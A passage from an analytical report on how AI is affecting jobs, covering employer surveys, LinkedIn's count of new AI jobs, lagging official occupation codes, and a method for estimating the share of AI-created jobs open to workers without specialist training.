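|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York area, services | 4% | 15% | 13% | just over a third |
| New York area, manufacturing | none | a handful | none | over 20% |
| Britain | 4% | not given | about 1% | over 60% |

Retraining is by far the most common response in both countries. In New York, it mostly prepares people to use AI in their current jobs rather than to take new ones. Firms teach staff to use chatbots, automate routine tasks and write better prompts. Employers treat prompt writing as a skill, not an occupation. Many firms also teach staff to check AI's output and watch for bias. Firms retrain people at every level of education, though somewhat more of those with degrees.

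The British retraining figure may be too high. In the UK government's *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a survey of 801 employers, 31% used AI but only 11% had given any staff AI training in the past year. So at most about a third of the employers using AI had trained staff in it, close to the New York figure for services.

*AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, a study of small and medium-sized British firms by Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, warns policymakers not to treat employers' training of staff as a sign that they will keep the jobs. Among the firms using AI, however, 95% had the same number of staff as a year earlier and 86% said job roles were unchanged, according to Workplace Insight's *Half of SMEs using AI with limited impact on headcount (so far)*.

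In August 2025, 13% of AI-using service firms in the New York area expected layoffs within six months, according to Fortune (2025). A year later, only 4% reported any layoffs. The two figures cover different half-years, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many of the expected layoffs didn't happen. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that employees expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while employers expect it to reduce employment.

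Job cuts were also rare in the largest American survey. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed about 117,000 responses to a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, which had a response rate of around 10%. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. Cuts were more common among firms that used AI in more parts of the business and spent more on it, so they may become more frequent as firms expand their use of AI.

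Percentages of firms can also be misleading, because they give a corner shop the same weight as a bank. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), AI adoption in late 2025 was 18% in one American survey that counted firms equally and 78% in another that weighted them by employment. If the firms cutting jobs are large, a small percentage of firms could affect a much larger percentage of workers.

In the euro area, firms that use AI a lot seem to be hiring. Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used a European Central Bank survey of 5,000 firms to compare those that use or invest in AI with those that don't. They found no overall difference in hiring or cuts, but firms that used AI frequently were 4% more likely to hire (Free Malaysia Today, *AI not hitting European jobs for now, says ECB*, 2026). Some were hiring extra people to develop and introduce AI while producing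 as before (Cyprus Mail, *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds*, 2026). But only 7% of euro-area firms used AI intensively in late 2025, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. Firms that are growing anyway may also be more likely both to hire and to buy AI.

### Which jobs shrink and which grow

The employer surveys above count staff but give little detail about which jobs they do. An exception is *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 734 American finance chiefs from near the end of 2025. Half said AI would not replace any roles at their company, and 44% named at least some that it would replace. Large firms expected to cut jobs because of AI in 2026, while small firms expected to add a few. Scaled up to the whole economy, their answers imply about 500,000 fewer jobs, less than 0.4% of the total.

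The expected change in the mix of jobs is less favourable to ordinary workers. The finance chiefs expected the share of their staff in routine clerical work to fall by more than two percentage points by 2028, mainly at large firms. They expected growth in skilled technical jobs, such as engineer and data analyst, to offset part of this fall, mainly at small firms. In describing AI's effect on office and administrative jobs, they mentioned replacement twice as often as improvement. For factory production jobs, they mentioned improvement about three times as often as replacement.

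These are forecasts, and the New York firms have shown how unreliable forecasts of layoffs can be. But computers brought the same shift from clerical to technical work.

### Checking AI or offering customers something new

A new task could last longer, and employ more people, if customers were paying for something they couldn't buy before. Many of the tasks the Danish workers reported exist only to catch a chatbot's mistakes, and these may disappear when the chatbot improves. In the 2025 version of their study, Humlum and Vestergaard classified 59% of the new AI tasks as managing AI, which covers checking its output, enforcing rules and fitting it into the workplace. The other 41% involved using AI to produce ideas, drafts or analysis.

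Even that 41% includes much that is not new to the customer, such as a letter that a clerk drafts with a chatbot. Teachers who use AI to adapt materials to each pupil are probably offering something new, but the researchers had no separate category for such tasks, so it is unclear how common they are. The American census survey doesn't show this either. Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms using AI did so only to help with existing tasks, so at most 34% could have said that it created new ones.

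Baslandze and colleagues asked finance chiefs why their firms invested in AI and compared the answers with the gains they reported. Firms trying to improve their products or reach more customers expected revenue per worker to grow about one percentage point more in 2026 than otherwise similar firms. Investing to cut labour costs had no clear link with such gains.

This is consistent with the Danish results, because a firm can sell a better product without giving anyone a task that feels new. A shop that uses AI to find more buyers needs more people to pack the orders, but a packer would have no reason to mention AI in a survey. Such jobs could be open to ordinary workers, but the finance chiefs who expected higher revenue generally did not expect to employ more people.

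## How to measure the share of AI jobs open to non-specialists

The finance chiefs expected AI to shift hiring towards engineers and analysts, but they gave no figure for how many of the new jobs an ordinary worker could enter. The formula for working one out is simple. For each AI-related occupation, multiply the number of jobs by the fraction that is accessible, add up the results, and divide by the total number of AI-related jobs. With n for the jobs in an occupation and a for its accessible fraction:

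accessible share = (n₁a₁ + n₂a₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Suppose AI has created the jobs in this table. All the numbers are invented.

| Occupation | Jobs | Accessible fraction | Accessible jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Data labellers | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Data-centre technicians | 60 | 70% | 42 |
| Building workers | 200 | 85% | 170 |

If only engineers and labellers are counted, 40 of 160 jobs are accessible, or 25%. Adding technicians raises the share to 82 of 220, or 37%, and adding building workers raises it to 252 of 420, or 60%. Analysts using the same table could therefore conclude either that AI jobs are mostly closed to ordinary workers or that they are about as open as existing American jobs.

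### Choices behind a single figure

The definition of an AI job can change the total more than anything else. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimates that 519,000 people in the United States develop AI systems. Under the older definition used by the same institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the figure would be nearly 28 million. The older definition included everyone in a list of occupations, while the new one includes only people who help to design, train or deploy AI systems, and it excludes about half of the ads for data scientists.

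To get their figure, Rathinam and Kinoshita trained software to recognise ads for AI development jobs. They then multiplied the share of such ads in each occupation by the number of people working in it. This assumes that AI developers make up the same share of job ads as of existing employees, which is doubtful in a fast-growing field. AI development ads made up 0.3% of all ads since 2010 but 0.8% in 2025, so the choice of years could change the estimate by a factor of two or more.

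The software's accuracy is also hard to judge. In a test on 108 ads, 86% of those it flagged were for AI development. But roughly half of the test ads were for AI development, compared with fewer than one in a hundred ads overall. If the software wrongly flagged four in every thousand ads for other jobs, about half of the 331,445 ads it flagged in 2025 would be mistakes.

The wording of the definition affects the accessible share more than these errors do. Rathinam and Kinoshita define AI development jobs as ones that require specialised knowledge, skills and abilities. Their sorting rules include some non-technical staff, such as project managers, but the definition excludes data labellers and data-centre guards. A study that used it would find almost no accessible jobs because it would leave them out before counting.

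Job titles are also an unreliable guide. PYMNTS's *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title* cites an Indeed analysis in which the number of frequently advertised titles that mention AI rose from 264 in 2022 to 822 in early 2026. Nearly two-thirds were outside traditional technology fields. Many, such as "AI marketing manager", are probably old jobs with a new name, and counting them would include jobs that use AI but weren't created by it.

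The second choice is whether to count people or working years. A labeller who works about 12 hours a week has 0.3 of a full-time job. A building worker who spends 18 months on a data centre provides 1.5 working years, or 0.15 of a job over a decade. With these weights, the invented example has 208 full-time jobs, of which 86.5 are accessible, so the share is 42% instead of 60%. Counting people is suitable for estimating how many got some work from AI, but working years are better for estimating how many could make a living from it.

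Subtracting lost jobs can also make the percentage meaningless. Suppose AI eliminated 150 call-centre jobs, 135 of them accessible. Across all four occupations, total jobs would still rise by 270 and accessible jobs by 117, a share of 43%. If only engineers and labellers are counted, total jobs rise by 10 but accessible jobs fall by 95, a share of minus 950%. It is therefore better to report the accessible share of the jobs created and, separately, the net change in the number of accessible jobs.

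The share also depends on the country. If 40 of the 60 labellers live abroad, 20 of the 120 engineering and labelling jobs in the United States are accessible, or 17%, compared with 25% worldwide. Companies can send labelling abroad more easily than cleaning or wiring, so worldwide figures tend to make AI jobs look more open to workers in rich countries than they are.

### Four tests of access

The share of AI jobs open to non-specialists is harder to measure than the number of jobs. Researchers have estimated it from the schooling of people already in the occupation, the requirements in job ads, official ratings of training time, and the previous jobs of those hired. None of these measures matches the one-year rule exactly, and each can make a job look more or less open than it is.

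One test is the schooling of people in the occupation, which Kalyani and colleagues used. The data are easy to get because the Census Bureau asks millions of people about both their job and their education. But the test counts most master electricians as ordinary workers, despite their long training. It also makes a job look closed to non-specialists when graduates take it only because they can't find anything better. And many people entered their occupation decades ago, when employers may have wanted more or less schooling than they do now.

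The requirements in job ads are up to date and describe new openings rather than existing staff. However, many ads don't state a minimum level of schooling, and an ad without a degree requirement may still ask for three years' experience. The number of ads is also a poor measure of the number of openings, because a labelling company can recruit hundreds of people with one ad, and a building contractor may find its crew through a union without advertising.

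O*NET's job zones, which rate how much training an occupation needs, come closest to the one-year rule. The US Labor Department also publishes a yearly list of education and training categories by occupation, which immigration lawyers use to tell professional jobs from others. AILA's *Agency Memos & Announcements* (2026) reports the edition that runs from July 2026 to June 2027. Both systems rate whole occupations, so they put apprentices in the same category as the people who train them. Neither has a specific rating for a job without its own occupation code. An analyst who classed data labellers as data-entry keyers would therefore count even expert labelling as easy to enter.

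**The previous jobs of people hired** are the only measure that shows who actually got in. Outlook Business' *AI Roles Lead LinkedIn's Fastest-Growing Jobs in 2026* reports, from LinkedIn data, that AI engineers usually have 3.7 years of experience. ZDNET's *Need a new job?* reports that AI consultants have about eight, and that most were previously founders, software engineers or product managers. But this measure doesn't show who else could have done the work. If laid-off writers take most of the labelling jobs, labelling looks closed to non-specialists even where a school leaver could do it. The measure also misses people with no online profile, who are more likely to be ordinary workers.

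The tests disagree most about the two groups that matter most to the total.

| Test | Data-centre electrician | General data labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling of people in the job | Looks open, since few have a degree | Looks closed, since many are graduates |
| Requirements in ads | Looks closed if the ad asks for a licence or experience | Looks open if the ad asks for no degree |
| O*NET job zone | Closed (zone three) | No rating of its own |
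| Previous jobs of people hired | Closed, apart from apprentices | Looks closed, since many come from professional jobs |

In the invented example, 85% of building workers had accessible jobs. That is plausible if "accessible" means only that the job needs no bachelor's degree. Under the one-year rule, only the apprentices, helpers and labourers would count. If they made up 20% of the crew, the accessible share of all four occupations would fall from 60% to 29%. Measured in working years, it would be 32%. Building workers are nearly half of the people in the example, so the choice of test for that one occupation can matter more than the choice between counting people and counting working years.

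The best way to measure this share is to use two tests and report both results. Job ads and training ratings show roughly who could enter AI jobs, and the previous jobs of people hired show who did. If the two results are far apart, ordinary workers may be losing out to better-qualified applicants, a problem that better training would do little to fix.

### LinkedIn's count of new AI jobs

The most quoted count of jobs created by AI is in LinkedIn's *Labor Market Report* (January 2026), which gives a worldwide total of 1.3 million new AI jobs between 2023 and 2025. Data annotators, LinkedIn's name for labellers, account for 774,000 of these, or 59%. The other 533,000 fall into four groups: AI engineers, heads of AI, forward-deployed engineers and product managers, and AI forensic analysts, who help to keep AI systems accountable.

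LinkedIn calls these "highly skilled jobs" in its heading, although most are in labelling. Alongside them, its report cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast that about 60% of new American jobs by 2030 will be in occupations that typically don't need a degree. That forecast covers the whole labour market, so it isn't evidence about AI jobs.

The report doesn't define a "new job", and its phrase "job opportunities" could include unfilled vacancies. LinkedIn probably counted the jobs that members list on their profiles. According to *Struggling to remain relevant during the AI watercooler chat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Sue Duke, LinkedIn's head of public policy, told Fortune that there had been "an explosion of them on the platform". LinkedIn's separate list of fast-growing jobs also uses changes in the roles on members' profiles from 2023 to 2025. These changes include new appointments and updated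 information, according to Social Media Today.

If the 1.3 million came from the same kind of data, a data scientist who changed their title to "AI engineer" could count as a new job. So could a labeller whose project lasted two days, and someone who worked for two labelling firms might count twice. LinkedIn doesn't say whether it subtracted people who had left.

### Whether the data-centre jobs are in the total

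LinkedIn also reported that data centres had created more than 600,000 net new jobs worldwide in the past year. Its statements conflict on whether these are part of the 1.3 million new jobs. Its press release *A New World of Work* (2026) includes data-centre technicians in the 1.3 million. But *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data*, by LinkedIn's chief operating officer, Dan Shapero, lists the two figures separately.

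The arithmetic supports Shapero. The five groups in the report add up to 1,307,000, which accounts for the whole total without data-centre technicians, so the press release was probably careless. A smaller overlap is still possible because LinkedIn's data-centre figure includes off-site jobs, and some off-site workers may be AI engineers.

Even if the two figures didn't overlap, adding them to get 1.9 million would be misleading, because one covers about two years and the other covers one. LinkedIn also calls only the data-centre figure "net", and doesn't explain what it subtracted. It probably didn't subtract the jobs that technicians left elsewhere, which an economist measuring net job creation would want to do.

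LinkedIn lists the most common roles among people hired for data centres. Roles that typically don't need a bachelor's degree, led by data-centre technician at 12% of hires, add up to 20%. Professional roles, led by data-centre engineer at 9%, add up to 21%. The other 59% of hires have titles LinkedIn doesn't list, so the share of hires in jobs that need no degree could be between 20% and 79%. The share under the one-year rule would be lower, because some technicians need a certificate or earlier experience.

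### The American figure

A later figure covers only the United States. CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* reports that LinkedIn added 639,000 AI-related job postings there between 2023 and 2025, including 75,000 for AI engineers. If these really are postings, the figure can't be compared with the worldwide one, because one posting can lead to no hires or to dozens.

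But "postings" may be a mistake. CBS News also says that LinkedIn analysed millions of members' profiles to find out which roles people had been hired for, and its figure covers the same years as the worldwide count. If both figures count roles on profiles, the United States has 49% of the world's new AI jobs. That seems high given how much labelling is done in poorer countries, and it probably reflects where LinkedIn has most of its active members as well as where the jobs are.

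LinkedIn's coverage is uneven. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s method note *LinkedIn data* uses 40% of the labour force as the threshold for adequate coverage of a country. India falls below it, yet is one of five countries that together account for more than 80% of LinkedIn's data-centre hires. Labellers in Kenya and the Philippines may also be less likely than American engineers to have a profile.

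### An accessible share from LinkedIn's figures

LinkedIn doesn't publish the share of AI jobs open to non-specialists, but its figures allow a rough calculation. The table assumes that non-specialists could do 10% of the jobs in the four non-labelling roles, as in the invented example, and half of the data-centre jobs, the middle of the possible range. The fraction for labelling jobs is the most uncertain, so the table shows three values for it.

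| Accessible fraction of labelling jobs | Five AI roles, counting people | Five AI roles, counting each labeller as 0.3 of a job | Five AI roles plus data-centre jobs, counting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19% | 15% | 29% |
| 50% | 34% | 22% | 39% |
| 75% | 48% | 30% | 49% |

The 10% is generous, since hardly anybody becomes a head of AI without experience. Setting it to zero would lower the second column by about four points. Every figure in the table is below half, while up to 59% of existing American jobs need no more than a high school diploma. LinkedIn's figures are worldwide, so the comparison is loose, but on these assumptions the new AI jobs are less open than existing jobs unless nearly all labelling work is accessible.

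These figures leave out many servicing jobs. The five roles don't include robotaxi depot workers, AI consultants or AI researchers, although the last two are near the top of LinkedIn's own list of fast-growing American jobs. LinkedIn's list of data-centre roles doesn't mention electricians or labourers, though some may be among the unnamed 59%. Some of the missing jobs are open to non-specialists and others aren't, so it's unclear whether including them would raise or lower the share. The figures also exclude indirect jobs and the jobs that AI eliminated.

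### Why official statistics lag

Official statistics don't yet separate most AI jobs from the rest, so they can't yet provide a better count. American agencies sort jobs with the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), whose last full edition dates from 2018. O*NET, which builds its more detailed occupations on the SOC, last revised its list of occupations in 2019 and updates its descriptions of skills on a five-year cycle.

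Neither list has a code for prompt engineers. Rawat (2026), in *Noise Is Signal*, searched O*NET for "prompt engineer" in June 2026 and got 20 results, none of which described the job. The first was a category of entertainers and sports performers, and others included civil and aerospace engineers. A search for "AI safety researcher" returned computer research scientists, a very broad category, along with animal breeders and proofreaders.

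The nearest official category to prompt engineering is "computer occupations, all other". Rawat compared the skills listed for that category with those in prompt engineering ads and found an overlap of 0.18, on a scale from 0 (no shared skills) to 1 (identical lists). A job without an occupation code has no job zone and no official figures on number of workers, wages or schooling, so an analyst can't apply two of the four access tests to it.

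The delay in adding new jobs to the official list of occupations is partly deliberate, because statisticians want to compare one year with the next and each change to the list breaks the comparison. They also need an occupation to be large and distinct enough for a survey to measure. The Census Bureau's index of job titles has a similar delay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking The Future Of Work by Updating Federal Job Classifications* argues that the outdated codes make it harder to plan training, and recommends including emerging technology jobs in the next edition.

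That edition is due in 2028. The Office of Management and Budget began the revision in June 2024 by asking for public comments in *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024). According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification*, a committee of federal agencies recommends changes and the Office makes the final decision. The Bureau expects the committee to finish by the beginning of 2027. But as of the latest version of the Bureau's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update*, the committee is still reviewing the first comments and doing its own research. It has not published any recommended changes, so the deadline looks tight.

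Usable numbers under the new codes will take even longer. The Bureau's main survey of jobs and wages combines three years of responses, and it did not fully switch to the 2018 codes until its May 2021 figures. With the same delay, the first figures based entirely on the 2028 codes would be for May 2031, about eight and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

The government has started to collect more information about AI and jobs, but most of it concerns jobs at risk. With its projections for 2025 to 2035, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published categories that show how exposed each occupation is to AI. It describes them in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* and warns that any effects on employment are highly uncertain.

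Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. If these occupations, which have about 10 million jobs, had grown at the average rate, they would have had about 100,000 more. The Bureau has no matching list of occupations where AI is adding jobs, so the official figures show possible losses much more clearly than gains.

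### Looking for new occupations in résumés

Some researchers look for new occupations in patterns in the text of résumés and job ads, without waiting for occupation codes to include them. In *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis*, Nordfors (2026) analysed 8.2 million American résumés from August 2022 to January 2026. Nordfors counts a group as an occupation only if its members share a vocabulary and also resemble one another in other ways.

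To test the vocabulary, Nordfors took 22 terms related to recent AI, such as "LLM" (large language model) and "OpenAI", and checked all 231 possible pairs. A pair counted as linked if the two terms appeared on the same résumés more often than they did after a computer shuffled each term at random among the résumés. In December 2023, 39 pairs were linked, no more than is normal for technology terms in general. A month later, 89 were linked. By the second half of 2025, 199 were, or 86% of pairs, compared with 41% for technology terms in general. So people who work with AI now share a vocabulary, and it formed quickly.

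The test of the people had a different result. Nordfors compared résumés that mentioned any of 22 AI terms with an equal number of other technology résumés. In late 2025, two AI résumés were about three times as likely to be closely alike as two taken at random from the whole sample. After Nordfors deleted the AI terms, they were no more likely to be closely alike than two taken at random.

In late 2022, by contrast, the AI résumés were twice as likely to be alike even without the AI terms, because most of the people had a background in machine learning or data science. After ChatGPT appeared, business analysts, project managers and marketers began to mention AI too. Nordfors concludes that AI is spreading through existing occupations rather than forming a new one, which fits the small number of ads for prompt engineers.

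The result provides little information about ordinary workers. Nordfors chose the 364 terms in the analysis to describe AI and information technology jobs, so labellers and depot workers would hardly appear. The résumés came from one company's résumé-writing tools. The sample of the narrowest group of technical AI specialists was too small to determine whether they form an occupation.

The test is also strict, so a real job can fail it if the people who do it are hard to tell apart from those in similar jobs. Data engineers failed because their vocabulary merged with that of other data jobs, yet thousands of employers hire people under that title.

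### Looking for new occupations in job ads

Rawat analyzed 84,988 job ads from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2024. Software grouped the ads that described similar work, and an occupation counted as established once at least 30 similar ads appeared in a quarter. Between 13% and 16% of ads didn't fit any group. Researchers usually discard such ads, but Rawat searched them for smaller groups of five or more, reasoning that a new occupation starts out too small to form a full group.

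There were 412 such groups, and 87 (21%) later grew into an established one. Rawat scored each group on six features, including how quickly it was growing, how similar its ads were, and whether different job sites described the work the same way. Human reviewers judged 77% of the highest-scoring groups to be coherent new occupations.

The top four in late 2024 were prompt engineer, AI safety researcher, foundation model engineer and agent systems engineer. All are technical jobs, and few if any are open to non-specialists. Rawat reports that all four became established by early 2025. This does not contradict Nordfors, because the two methods measure different things. Employers can describe a job in consistent terms while hiring people from many backgrounds to do it. Data engineers, for example, pass Rawat's test but fail Nordfors's.

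The method worked least well for the jobs that ordinary workers might get. Rawat lists "AI tutor" and "AI content moderator" as false positives. The "AI tutor" group mixed ads for teaching schoolchildren with ads for writing material for chatbots, which is a form of data labelling. Ads for AI content moderators rose quickly and then collapsed within six months. Rawat treats such spikes as errors because a short burst of gig work isn't a stable occupation.

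That is reasonable for updating an official list, but not for measuring access. Work that lasts six months still employs people, and leaving it out would make AI jobs look less open than they were. It is better to keep such jobs in the count and weight them by working years, so that they count for less.

### A practical recipe

An analyst with access to ordinary research data could estimate the accessible share in seven steps.

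1. Choose the country, the period and the kinds of job. Write down a list of occupations before looking at any numbers, and include servicing jobs that need no knowledge of AI, such as depot cleaner and data-centre guard. Count user jobs and indirect jobs separately, because AI's part in creating them is much harder to establish.
2. Estimate the number of people in each occupation whose main task is servicing AI. For engineers, use Rathinam and Kinoshita's method, with employment from official statistics and recent job ads. For data centres and robotaxis, use the operators' and contractors' staff numbers. For labellers, use the labelling companies' records and remove people who appear in more than one.
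3. Convert people into working years, using paid hours and the length of each project.
4. Split each occupation into beginners' posts and experienced posts, and give each its own accessible fraction.
5. Estimate each accessible fraction twice, once from ads and training requirements and once from the schooling and previous jobs of people recently hired.
6. Calculate the share with both sets of fractions, in people and in working years. Then repeat the calculation without each occupation in turn, to show which one the answer depends on.
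7. Estimate the accessible jobs that AI eliminated, and give the net change as a number of jobs.

Most of the data on engineers already exist. The biggest gap is in labelling, where companies know each person's hours but don't publish them. Government payroll records wouldn't fill the gap, because they cover only employees and many labellers are contractors. They also rarely include occupation. Researchers could use tax records of payments to contractors, but they would need government permission and a list of labelling companies.

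A few extra questions in an official household survey would help more. The survey behind the monthly American unemployment rate covers roughly 50,000 people with jobs. Interviewers could ask them whether their main task is servicing AI, how long a beginner would need to learn the job, and what they did before. If one in 200 answered yes to the first question, one month's survey would include about 250 people who service AI. That is enough to estimate the share of these jobs open to non-specialists to within about six percentage points either way, or slightly more after accounting for the survey's complex design. Asking new households over several months would narrow the margin, and the answers wouldn't depend on whether anyone had created an occupational code for the job.
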